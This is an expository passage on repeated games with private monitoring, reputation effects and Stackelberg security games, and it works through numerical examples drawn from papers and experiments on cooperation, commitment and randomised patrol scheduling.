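One solution is to make players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so that they don't need to know what the other has seen. In a simple version, each player cooperates after a good signal and defects with probability φ after a bad one. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by one point now but raises the probability that the other cooperates in the next round by φ(q − p), which is worth 5δφ(q − p). The loss and gain are equal if φ = 1/[5δ(q − p)], or about 49 percent at δ = 0.9. Every strategy then earns the same against this one, so following it is a best response whatever the other player has seen. If both players start by cooperating, they average 4.89, the same as with measured punishments and a public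 signal.

In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's plan remains optimal whatever the other has seen. Earlier researchers used these equilibria to prove folk theorems for the Prisoner's Dilemma, mainly with nearly perfect signals. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011) extended the result to general games and almost any private signals, however noisy, if players are patient enough and each can receive enough different signals. For a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the paper's stated condition requires eight possible signals per player, although the proof needs only six. Sugaya's 2022 published version covers two-player games. Neither version requires the players to talk or observe a shared random draw.

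His proof divides the game into long phases. At the start of each phase, a player can adopt a generous or a harsh strategy towards the other, and does equally well with either. Each player can therefore reward or punish the other by changing the probability of being generous in the next phase. Within a phase, players do have to reason about what the others have seen, and they communicate through their actions.

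### The trouble with indifference

The theorem shows that private signals don't rule out cooperation, but not that people would find these equilibria or keep to them. Block and Levine object that the equilibria depend on "elaborately calibrated indifference", which makes them hard to play and unlikely to occur in practice. In the simple example, a player has no reason to retaliate 49 percent of the time rather than never. The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium had the same problem because it required the follower to randomize.

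Indifference also leaves cooperation open to invasion. Suppose a few people who always defect join a population that uses the 49 percent rule. Against a follower of the rule, defectors and other followers both earn 4.89. Against a defector, another defector earns 1, while a follower earns about 0.22 because they sometimes cooperate after a mistaken good signal. Defectors therefore do better on average in every mixed population, and they spread until nobody cooperates. In *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, Heller (2017) proved that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium other than constant defection is vulnerable to a sequence of invasions that ends in stable defection.

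This objection applies to particular ways of sustaining cooperation. Stable alternatives exist if the players' private signals are sufficiently correlated or if the players can report their signals to each other. Heller left open whether stable cooperation is possible with independent private signals and no communication. If it isn't, he notes, communication could be critical to collusion between firms whose private information is only weakly correlated, which would matter for antitrust law.

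Block and Levine suggest adding a small chance that players recognize each other's code of conduct. Simpler strategies often leave only a small gain from deviating, and even a slight risk of being recognized can outweigh that gain, as it did in their Prisoner's Dilemma with many rounds. They prove that adding this chance can turn approximate equilibria with private signals into strict ones. But players then need some binding commitment to their codes, and repetition was supposed to make such commitment unnecessary.

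### How people respond to possible mistakes

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied noisy repeated play with 384 participants at Harvard. After each round, a pair continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions, the computer reversed each intended action with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's actual action but not the intended one. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session.

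With a benefit of 3, constant defection is the only equilibrium, and participants cooperated 32 percent of the time in their last four games. With benefits of 4, 5 and 8, which allow cooperative equilibria, they cooperated 49, 61 and 59 percent of the time. The table shows how behaviour varied with the error rate when the benefit was 8.

| | No errors | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
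| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperation after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

An error rate of 1/16 did not significantly change overall cooperation, and participants became much more tolerant of a first defection. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the defection was a mistake. Most of the common cooperative strategies punished only after two or three defections.

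Tolerating an isolated defection can be rational in these games. Fudenberg and colleagues found that, with a benefit of 8, it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate until defections occur in two consecutive rounds, and then defect forever. This isn't an equilibrium without errors, because a player could defect once without being punished. With errors, a deliberate defection is risky because an accidental one in the next round would end cooperation. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, was never an equilibrium in the noisy games, because one mistake can start a long exchange of retaliation.

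However, some players had not settled on a best response. In the games with cooperative equilibria, between 14 and 23 percent always defected, although cooperative strategies earned more. FORRT's replication record for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one successful replication, from 2016.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, tested whether better evidence of defection increases cooperation. They recruited 144 students in Konstanz and analysed data from 136. Pairs chatted for two minutes before each game, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.8. Both players saw a signal of each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20 percent of the time. In one group, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action, so a mismatch proved that exactly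 one of them had defected.

If players punish only when their signals differ, they avoid false alarms (p = 0) and catch a lone defector 68 percent of the time. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if the continuation probability is at least 0.54. With independent errors, the minimum for cooperation is 0.81, just above the 0.8 used in the experiment. In theory, matching signals should therefore have led to more cooperation, but participants cooperated 78 percent of the time with matching signals and 79 percent with independent errors.

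More than half of the participants with matching signals used mismatches to decide when to punish, and an estimated 40 percent defected permanently after the first mismatch. With independent errors, an estimated 76 percent always cooperated. When players had cooperated and only the signal about their partner was bad, they cooperated again 33 percent of the time if the signal proved that the partner had defected and 79 percent of the time if it didn't. The clearer evidence led to harsher punishment, and over the first five rounds of the later games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with matching signals, compared with 9 with independent errors.

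Bao and colleagues suggest that cooperation with independent errors may have been high because the continuation probability was so close to the minimum. That would not explain why participants were so lenient. Chatting may have made them care more about their partners, but both groups could chat, so the experiment can't isolate this effect.

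## Reputation as a substitute for visible commitment

Two players who meet repeatedly can punish each other for defecting. A hotel guest who will never return can't punish the hotel, and cares only about her own stay. But she can read earlier guests' reviews, and the hotel knows that later guests will read hers. Such a record can replace a visible commitment, even if it contains many errors.

*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the example of a firm that serves a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer chooses a customised or a standard product. The firm's payoff is listed first.

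| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm one point more than high effort. In a single meeting, the firm therefore chooses low effort, the customer buys the standard product, and each gets 1. A customer prefers the customised product if she thinks high effort is more likely than not, so a firm that could visibly commit to high effort would get 2.

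### A small chance that the firm is committed

Suppose customers think there is a small probability μ that the firm is a committed type, which makes high effort in every period. Otherwise it is an ordinary firm with the payoffs in the table. After each period, everyone sees an imperfect signal of the firm's effort, and later customers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

An ordinary firm has made no commitment, but it can imitate the committed type by always choosing high effort. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that this protects a patient firm when customers see its past actions perfectly. Their 1992 paper, *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*, extended the result to noisy signals. However small μ is, a sufficiently patient firm earns nearly 2 or more in every Nash equilibrium. If customers know that the firm is ordinary, there is always an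 equilibrium in which it chooses low effort forever and earns 1.

### How long customers can stay sceptical

Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, derived explicit bounds by measuring how far customers' expectations are from what the committed type would produce. If the committed type produces each signal with probability P and customers expect it with probability Q, the divergence between the two distributions is the sum of P ln(P/Q) over all signals, which is zero if P and Q are equal for every signal.

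1. Customers believe with probability μ that the firm is committed. The probability they give to any record of signals is therefore at least μ times the probability that the committed type would produce it.
2. For every record, the ratio of the committed type's probability to the customers' is at most 1/μ, and its logarithm is at most −ln μ. The divergence for the whole record is an average of these logarithms, so it is also at most −ln μ.
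3. The divergence for the whole record equals the sum of the expected divergences in each period.

If an ordinary firm always makes high effort, the expected sum of the divergences is therefore at most −ln μ, for a record of any length and in any equilibrium.

Let μ be 0.01, so that −ln μ is about 4.6. Suppose a bad signal follows high effort 10 percent of the time and low effort 90 percent of the time (p = 0.1 and q = 0.9). A customer who buys the standard product thinks high effort is at most an even chance, so she expects a good signal at most half the time. The true probability is 90 percent, which makes the divergence in that period at least

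0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368.

Dividing 4.6 by 0.368 gives 12.5, so on average no more than about 13 customers will ever buy the standard product. If the signals are right only 60 percent of the time, the divergence is at least 0.020 and the limit rises to about 230 customers. The prior probability μ matters much less than the quality of the signals, since lowering it from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand only doubles these limits.

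The imitating firm earns 0 instead of 2 in each period in which it faces a sceptical customer. The table shows the average payoff that imitation guarantees at different discount factors δ, and the most the firm could earn if customers knew it was ordinary. The firm can always get at least 1 by choosing low effort.

| Signals right | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 | δ = 0.9999 | Highest payoff if known to be ordinary |
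|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 1.75 | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 60% of the time | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 | 1.00 |

Poor signals delay the benefit of a reputation but also increase it. A firm that customers know to be ordinary can earn at most the larger of 1 and 2 − p/(q − p), because false alarms trigger punishments that lower its payoff. At 60 percent accuracy, the firm can earn more than 1 only if customers are at least slightly unsure of its type.

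In the one-shot market game, the follower acted on the signal only if its doubt exceeded the error rate. Here, a doubt of one percent is enough even when the error rate is 40 percent, because evidence accumulates.

The guarantee depends on each customer caring only about her own purchase. A long-lived opponent may hold back even when she expects high effort, because of what might happen later. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* derives a bound for games with a long-lived opponent that is generally lower than Fudenberg and Levine's.

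### Where the committed type comes from

The theory assumes that some firms might be bound to high effort but doesn't explain why they would be. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational player would choose such a commitment. In their chain-store game, an incumbent faces a possible entrant in each of a series of markets. Fighting an entrant lowers both sides' payoffs, so the incumbent benefits only if fighting keeps later entrants out. David Kreps and Robert Wilson had shown in 1982 that a small probability that the incumbent is predisposed to fight deters entry in all but the last markets.

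Adolph and Wolfstetter replaced this predisposition with a choice. With a small probability, the incumbent can bind itself at the start to a plan for every market, and entrants see a signal of the plan that is almost always right. In the only equilibrium outcome, entrants enter every market and the incumbent never fights.

As in Bagwell's theorem, entrants are certain which plan a bound incumbent has chosen, so they ignore the signal. Suppose the plan includes fighting, and consider the last market where it does. An incumbent that isn't bound would copy the plan in all earlier markets if doing so kept the entrant out of this one. The entrant would then learn nothing from past conduct about whether the incumbent was bound, so it would still think the incumbent probably wasn't, and would enter. A bound incumbent would therefore have done better to leave this last fight out of its plan.

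The proof excludes plans that involve randomizing, a limitation Adolph and Wolfstetter acknowledge. It also depends on entrants being certain which plan a bound incumbent would choose. *Reputation with noisy precommitment* (Levine and Martinelli, 1998) studies a long-lived player who commits to one action while a series of short-lived players receive signals that become more accurate over time. The short-lived players may also end up ignoring the signals, but the paper shows that commitment can work if the long-lived player sometimes chooses another action by mistake and the signals are informative enough.

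The two papers are consistent, because mistakes create the doubt missing from the chain-store model. The possibility that an incumbent fights out of temperament would create it too. So a reputation can be useful to a calculating player, but only if others think that some players don't calculate this way.

### What the record has to reveal

Fudenberg and Levine's result requires signals that statistically identify the committed type's strategy, meaning that no other strategy produces the same signal frequencies. This can fail if customers must buy before the firm chooses its effort, because without a purchase they can't learn what the firm would have done. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium of such a game in which customers never buy and the firm earns nothing, even though customers believe the firm may be committed to high effort.

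Conditional commitments are especially hard to identify. A country that wants to deter attacks needs a reputation for fighting when attacked and staying peaceful otherwise. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) considers a case in which outsiders see when the country fights, but not whether it detected an attack. If it fights half the time, it may be retaliating or choosing at random, and only a policy of retaliating deters attacks.

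Luo and Wolitzky found that the answer depends on when fighting hurts the country least. The example payoffs below meet their conditions.

| | No attack detected | Attack detected |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Fight** | 0.3 | 0 |

Fighting lowers the country's payoff by 0.7 if it has detected no attack and by 0.3 if it has. For any given frequency of fighting, the country therefore does best to fight when it has detected an attack. Outsiders who see it fight as often as a retaliating country would can infer that it retaliates. If its detection is 90 percent accurate, a patient country is sure of a payoff of almost 0.9, the same as if it could commit to retaliating.

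Suppose instead that fighting without an attack earns 0.8 rather than 0.3, perhaps because the country can seize territory. Fighting when there has been no attack then lowers the country's payoff by only 0.2, so an uncommitted country would rather fight at those times than after an attack. Outsiders can no longer infer from the same record that the country retaliates. If they think a committed type is very unlikely, they attack, and the country gets only about 0.37.

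Even in the favourable case, the result can fail if outsiders think the country might be a type that fights at random but as often as the retaliating type. Luo and Wolitzky show that the result still holds if the retaliating type is sufficiently more likely than these random types.

A reputation for honest announcements raises the same difficulty. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) note in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* that Fudenberg and Levine's results imply that reputation can replace a legal commitment for an almost perfectly patient institution. But if listeners see only past messages and never learn whether they were true, they can tell how often an adviser gave warnings but not in what circumstances. Luo and Wolitzky show that adding a small, suitably chosen cost of lying can solve this problem for many kinds of communication.

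Customers also need a reasonable idea of what a committed firm's record would look like. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong, 2026) studies what happens when their idea is slightly wrong. Suppose high effort produces a good signal 60 percent of the time, but customers think a committed firm would produce one 60.1 percent of the time. No real firm can match this, so even a record of constant high effort fits an ordinary firm slightly better than a committed one. Vong proves that a patient ordinary firm then earns no more than if customers knew its type, so here it earns 1 instead of nearly 2.

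This result concerns extremely patient firms. With such a small error, customers' odds that the firm is committed would take about half a million periods of high effort to fall by two thirds, even if customers expected an ordinary firm to make the same effort. If they expected a committed firm to produce 70 percent good signals, the same fall would take only about 49 periods. The direction of the error also matters. If customers expected 59 percent, the firm could match that record by making low effort in one period out of 20, and Vong's results imply that its reputation would survive.

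### When honest work looks suspicious

Wanting to look good can also lead an honest player to act badly. Suppose half of all cars brought to a mechanic need a new engine and half need only a tune-up. One mechanic in ten is dishonest and replaces every engine. Motorists see which repairs a mechanic has done, but not which ones were necessary. They stop hiring a mechanic once they think the probability that he is dishonest exceeds 30 percent.

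If honest mechanics do the right repairs, one new engine raises the probability that a mechanic is dishonest from 10 to 18 percent, and a second raises it to 31 percent. After replacing one engine, a mechanic who cares enough about future business will therefore do a tune-up on the next car, whatever it needs. Motorists expect this, so they don't hire him. A single new engine is then enough to end his business, so the same reasoning applies to the first car. Nobody hires the mechanic, even though nine in ten mechanics would prefer to do honest work.

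In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) built a model in which the wish to look good in the current period destroys all gains from trade. They also showed that players can avoid this loss if they all have long-run objectives. A motorist who expects to need many repairs has a reason to try a mechanic and learn from the result, whereas a motorist who needs only one repair leaves the learning to others.

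Forgetting does not easily solve the problem. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* studies motorists who see only recent periods. If they see many, bad signals still stop them from hiring, and the resulting gap in the record discourages later motorists too. If they see only a few, the market survives, but they never learn enough from the record to change their decisions.

### Why reputations fade

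Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee concerns the firm's payoff from the start of the game, and the firm's reputation may not last. Mailath, Samuelson and Martin Cripps proved in 2004 that, under fairly general conditions, noisy signals eventually make customers practically certain that an ordinary firm isn't committed.

Suppose instead that customers remained unsure forever. They would have to believe that an ordinary firm was behaving almost exactly like a committed one, because otherwise they could eventually use the signals to tell the two apart. They would then keep buying the customised product regardless of the latest signals. Once the firm realised this, it would switch to low effort, and customers could begin to distinguish it from a committed firm by its record.

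A high expected payoff at the start is compatible with this decline because, for any fixed discount factor, payoffs far enough in the future add little to the total. If signals are right two thirds of the time, a patient enough ordinary firm can expect an average payoff of at least 1.75, even in equilibria where it almost certainly ends up making low effort forever and customers buy the standard product. The decline still matters to anyone who deals with the firm late in its life.

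Reputations can last longer if customers see less. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Qingmin Liu in which each customer sees only the firm's previous action. The firm exerts high effort to gain customers' trust, exploits that trust with low effort, and then rebuilds it. In a model by Mehmet Ekmekci, a rating agency sees all the signals but publishes only one of a few possible ratings. Customers never learn enough to identify the firm's type, and there is an equilibrium in which a patient firm's expected payoff stays close to 2 after every history.

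### The same name over time

A record is useful only if the player who earned it is the one who will act next. Firms can change owners, restaurants can change chefs, and the owner of a trading program can update it without changing its name. Mailath and Samuelson point out that a diner who has a disappointing meal at a familiar restaurant may conclude that something has changed, rather than that the earlier meals were misleading.

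Rare changes of this kind can make a reputation permanent. In a model by Ekmekci, Gossner and Andrea Wilson, the firm can be replaced after any period without customers seeing it, and the new firm is again committed with probability μ. Customers can therefore never rule out that the current firm is committed, and even a firm with a terrible record can rebuild its reputation. With μ = 0.01, δ = 0.999 and signals that are right 90 percent of the time, their bound guarantees an ordinary firm a payoff of about 1.93 after any history if replacements occur once in 1,000 periods on average. If they occur once in ten periods, the guarantee falls to about 1.39, because the record is much weaker evidence about the current firm.

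Replacement can also give a competent firm a reason to keep making high effort. In another of Mailath and Samuelson's models, customers want to know whether a firm is competent or inept, and an inept firm always makes low effort. Without replacement, customers would eventually be so sure that a firm was competent that one more good result would hardly affect their opinion. If an inept firm might have taken over unseen, customers remain unsure, so the competent firm has to keep showing them that it is competent. Mailath and Samuelson prove that, if effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always makes high effort.

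A player who can change names can escape a bad record. Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Reputation-driven industry dynamics*, model a competitive industry in which firms that have done poorly leave, and some return under a new name. In the steady state, newcomers have the lowest reputation of any active firm. A firm can therefore never do much worse than a newcomer, which limits how severely customers can punish it. Honest newcomers also start with the same poor reputation as firms that have just changed names.

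Players can also plan from the start to give up a good reputation. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) warned that internet sellers could build a reputation quickly, intending to exploit it, because they have so many potential customers that they can do without repeat business for a while. Such a seller's record may be accurate but still a poor guide to how the seller will behave in the next sale.

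## Security games with attackers who see only part of the defence

Airports usually have more places to guard than patrols to guard them. If the police always guard the same terminal, an attacker who watches for a few days will choose another. The police can do better by assigning patrols at random each day, with fixed probabilities. An attacker who watches for long enough can learn the probabilities, but not where the patrols will be tomorrow.

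*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines a security game between a defender and an attacker by a set of targets, a limited number of guards, and each side's payoffs from an attack on each target, with and without a guard. A guard always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. For example, an attacker may care about a target's propaganda value while the defender cares about the damage.

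Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, a landmark and a power station. If the attacker hits a guarded target, both sides get zero. The table shows their payoffs if the target is unguarded.

| | Landmark | Power station |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker gains** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defender loses** | 4 | 8 |

If the guard is at the landmark with probability *c*, attacking the landmark earns the attacker 3(1 − *c*) on average and attacking the power station earns *c*. The attacker prefers the landmark when *c* is below 0.75. The defender therefore guards the landmark just under 75 percent of the time. The attacker then chooses the landmark, and the defender loses about 1 on average. If the attacker chose the power station instead, the defender would lose about 6.

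### What a mixed commitment is worth

A defender who fixes these probabilities and keeps to them has committed to a mixed strategy. Unlike a player who randomizes in a Nash equilibrium, a committed leader can include in its mix an action that it would rather not take.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives a small example, with the leader's payoffs first.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
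|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top always earns the leader one point more than bottom. If both players move at once, the leader plays top, the follower plays left and the leader gets 2. Now suppose the leader commits to playing top with probability *p*, and the follower knows *p*. Left earns the follower *p* and right earns 1 − *p*, so the follower plays right if *p* is below one half and left if it is above. The leader earns

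- 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p* if *p* is below one half, and
- 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* if *p* is above one half.

The leader does best with *p* at one half, where it earns 3.5 if the follower chooses right. A leader who cannot randomize can still earn 3 by committing to bottom, so Garrido-Merchán's claim that such a leader captures none of this gain doesn't hold in this game. Randomizing adds the last half point.

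Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This is mainly because the leader can commit to its own equilibrium strategy, and the follower will choose a best reply to it. If several replies are equally good for the follower, by convention it picks the one the leader likes best. An earlier version, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), notes that the guarantee fails with three or more players.

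### An optimum on the edge

When the leader plays top with probability *p* = 1/2, the follower is indifferent between left and right. The leader gets 3.5 if the follower plays right but only 1.5 if the follower plays left, and a follower who believes that *p* is 50.1 percent will play left. The leader can guard against this by lowering *p* to 1/2 − δ, where δ is a safety margin, which earns 3.5 − δ if the follower plays right. With a margin of five percentage points, the leader gets 3.45 unless the follower overestimates *p* by more than five points.

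A very small margin gives the leader little protection, because the follower loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong reply. At δ = 0.01, a careless or spiteful follower who plays left loses 0.02, while the leader loses 2.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that optimal mixed commitments almost always have this weakness. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's payoffs at random from a continuous distribution. With probability one, the leader has exactly one optimal commitment, which is either a single action or a mixture to which the follower has another best reply that is worse for the leader.

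1. For each reply, take all the leader's mixtures to which it is a best reply. Within this region, the leader's payoff is a linear function of the probabilities.
2. A linear function reaches its highest value at a corner of the region.
3. A corner at which the leader randomizes also belongs to the region of some other reply, so the follower is indifferent between the two.
4. The two replies could give the leader the same payoff only by coincidence, which has probability zero when payoffs are random.

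In the small example, the leader would be safe at *p* = 1/2 only if its payoffs in the left and right columns had the same total, but the totals are 3 and 7. Bulinski and colleagues also show that when payoffs vary over a wide range, the leader's possible loss is unlikely to be negligible.

Mixed commitments can still be useful. Von Stengel and Zamir showed, and the 2026 paper restates, that in almost every game the leader can get as close as it likes to the ideal payoff, even if the follower breaks every tie against it. The leader only has to choose a commitment that makes its preferred response slightly better for the follower than any other.

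The theorem on instability doesn't strictly cover security games, because it assumes that every payoff is drawn separately. In a security game, many combinations of actions share the same payoff, since guards elsewhere don't affect the result of an attack. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the optimal commitment is always stable. But the commitment in the landmark example is unstable. If the defender guards the landmark exactly 75 percent of the time, its loss rises from 1 to 6 when the attacker switches targets. A margin of five percentage points raises the expected loss only from 1 to 1.2.

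### When the best defence is the same either way

An attacker might not watch at all. In the simultaneous equilibrium of the landmark game, the guard is still at the landmark 75 percent of the time, and the attacker chooses the landmark with probability two thirds. The defender loses about 2.67, compared with 1 when the attacker observes the commitment. Being observed therefore helps the defender, but it doesn't change how often the guard should be at the landmark.

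Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in a large class of security games, every optimal commitment for the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. In these games, the attacker can attack only one target, and any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of it. Their proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's. This changes how often the attacker chooses each target in equilibrium, but not the defender's equilibrium strategies. Those strategies minimise the attacker's best available payoff, and Korzhyk and colleagues show that optimal commitments do too.

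Patrols at Los Angeles International Airport meet the condition because each covers a single place. The US Federal Air Marshals, who fly armed on commercial flights, do not, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. A marshal could in principle meet it by travelling as an ordinary passenger on one of the flights, but would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and attackers would have to believe that commitment.

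When guards must cover targets in groups, the two strategies can differ greatly. In one of the paper's examples, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or two others that don't interest the attacker. The defender gets 10 from an attack on target 1 if it is guarded and 9 if it isn't, but −2 or −3 from an attack on target 2. If the attacker can watch, the defender covers the first pair only half the time, because more protection would make target 1 less attractive than target 2, and gets 9.5. If the attacker can't watch, in equilibrium the defender always covers the first pair, the attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets −2.

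Korzhyk and colleagues measured how often the optimal commitment is not an equilibrium strategy by generating 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack, this happened in fewer than 6 percent of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of possible guard schedules grew. It happened much more often with two or three simultaneous attacks.

Another of their examples shows why. Attackers can hit two of three targets, and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 from an attack on the first target if it is unguarded and 10 if it is guarded. For each of the other two, the defender loses 3 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attackers are watching, guarding the first target two thirds of the time is enough to deter them from attacking it, and the defender loses 5 in total. If they can't watch, guarding it doesn't deter them and reduces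 the loss by only 1, so in equilibrium the defender leaves it unguarded and loses 12.5 in total.

In this example, a defender who doesn't know whether the attackers are watching has good reason to guard the first target. If they aren't watching and play their equilibrium strategy, the defender loses about 12.83 with the deterrent schedule, only 0.33 more than with the equilibrium schedule. If they are watching, the deterrent schedule saves the defender 7.5.

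### Attackers who might be watching

*Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) models a game in which the leader doesn't know whether the follower has seen its strategy. There is a known chance that the follower sees the exact probabilities of the leader's actions, and otherwise the follower sees nothing.

The leader may then have to choose at random between several mixed strategies, as the following game from the paper shows.

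| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays top** | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| **Leader plays bottom** | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays each row half the time, the follower plays left or right, and the leader earns 0.5. If the follower always sees the probabilities, the leader can play top eight times out of nine, the follower replies with far left, and the leader earns about 9.11. The leader earns the same by playing bottom eight times out of nine, in which case the follower replies with far right.

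Suppose the follower sees the leader's probabilities 99 percent of the time. If the leader always used the mostly-top schedule, a follower who saw nothing would expect that schedule and play far left. The leader would then switch to the mostly-bottom schedule, which earns it more against far left. In the only equilibrium, the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between the schedules, and the follower sees which one it chose 99 percent of the time and otherwise has to guess. The leader earns about 9.03, so a one percent chance of going unseen lowers its payoff by less than 0.1.

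To solve larger games, the three researchers start with a few of the leader's possible strategies, find an equilibrium, add the leader's best response to it, and repeat until the leader has no better response. They prove that this process always ends. On random games with 15 actions for each player, the method took only a few rounds, and the leader's payoff rose with the chance of being observed. The leader very rarely needed to choose between mixed strategies. Somebody has to estimate the chance that an attacker is watching, which is a practical difficulty, although in some families of games the best strategy stayed the same over a wide range of estimates.

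### Learning the probabilities from a sample

An attacker who watches every day still sees only where the guards went, and has to infer the probabilities with which the defender places them. In *Security games with limited surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues note that earlier work typically assumed attackers learn these probabilities exactly, and they introduce a model without this assumption. In this line of work, attackers start with a belief about the defence and update it after each observation. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues), attackers also bear a cost for surveillance and choose when to strike.

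Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, report that in simulations with attackers who learn from samples, the defender sometimes got more than the Stackelberg payoff. They also report that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases quickly. They study a simpler follower, who treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and chooses the best reply to them.

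Suppose the leader makes the ideal commitment in Garrido-Merchán's example, playing top with probability exactly one half, and such a follower watches for an odd number of days. Half the time, the follower sees top more often than bottom and plays left. The leader's average payoff is therefore 2.5 however long the follower watches. The table shows how much the leader gains by using the best margin for each number of days.

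| Days observed | 11 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff with no margin | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Best margin (percentage points) | 27 | 12 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Leader's payoff with best margin | 3.18 | 3.37 | 3.45 | 3.48 |

With 11 days of observation, the leader's payoff is only slightly above the 3 it would get by always playing bottom. As the observation period grows from 101 to 10,001 days, the shortfall from the ideal payoff of 3.5 drops from about 0.13 to 0.02.

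Muthukumar and Sahai prove similar results for games with many actions. In most games that are not zero-sum, if the ideal commitment is mixed, any uncertainty about it, however small, reduces its value to the leader. Their robust commitments lie slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired reply, instead of on its border. As the follower makes more observations, the leader's payoff from these commitments approaches the Stackelberg payoff. A robust commitment is easy to calculate once the ideal one is known. They also show that a leader can gain only a limited amount by misleading the follower about the probabilities it has committed to.

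In zero-sum games, a follower's mistakes help the leader. In one example, the leader plays its first action with probability *p*, and the follower's three replies give the leader *p*, 1 − *p* or 3 − 4*p*. The leader can guarantee itself at least 0.5 by choosing *p* = 1/2. If the follower sees one action and assumes the leader always takes it, it chooses the third reply after the first action and the first reply after the second. With *p* = 1/2, these replies give the leader 1 and 0.5, an average of 0.75.

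Margins work only if the follower relies on the record. A follower already certain of the leader's probabilities would ignore a misleading sample, as in Bagwell's theorem, so the leader could gain by secretly playing top every time. Muthukumar and Sahai avoid this problem by assuming that the follower doesn't know the leader's payoffs. That seems reasonable for an attacker who knows little about a security agency's priorities, but less so for a rival government that has studied them for years.

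For the same reason, an attacker who is already certain of the probabilities would pay nothing for surveillance.

### Attackers who misread the defence

Attackers may also misjudge the probabilities in a predictable direction. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Tambe and three colleagues, 2010) allows for anchoring, a tendency to start by assuming every possibility is equally likely and to adjust too little after seeing evidence.

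Suppose the attacker in the landmark game gives 20 percent weight to the assumption that the guard is equally likely to be at either target, and 80 percent to the true probabilities. The defender can then guard the landmark up to about 81 percent of the time before the attacker's estimate reaches 75 percent. This lowers the defender's loss from 1 to 0.75. But if the attacker sees the probabilities accurately, they will choose the power station and the defender will lose 6.5, so exploiting a bias is riskier than keeping a margin.

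Pita and Tambe's group tested their methods on 218 people, who played 2,960 games under four levels of observability. A model that combined anchoring with protection against small mistakes earned the defender significantly more than existing approaches. This is good evidence that allowing for human error can help the defender, although volunteers in an experiment may behave differently from people planning an attack. Muthukumar and Sahai point out that the model shifts the attacker's belief by a fixed rule rather than by drawing random samples of the defender's behaviour, so the attacker's response remains predictable.

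The defender can make mistakes too, for instance when a patrol fails to reach its assigned location. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* allows for errors in carrying out the schedule and in observing it. Earlier strategies performed poorly under these conditions, and the paper presents an algorithm, RECON, that computes more robust ones.

Security agencies have used game-theoretic schedules since 2007. Bulinski and colleagues list systems for checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, air marshals' flights, US Coast Guard patrols, fare inspections and patrols against poachers. Their adoption shows that agencies find the schedules practical, but it is much weaker evidence about what attackers see, because attacks on airports are so rare that a year without one would be likely under almost any schedule. Fare dodging and poaching are common enough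 to provide a better test. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual as evidence that attackers gather much of their information from public sources. This supports the assumption that attackers study their targets, but it doesn't show that they can estimate the probabilities in a guard's schedule to within a few percentage points.

### Guards whom nobody can see

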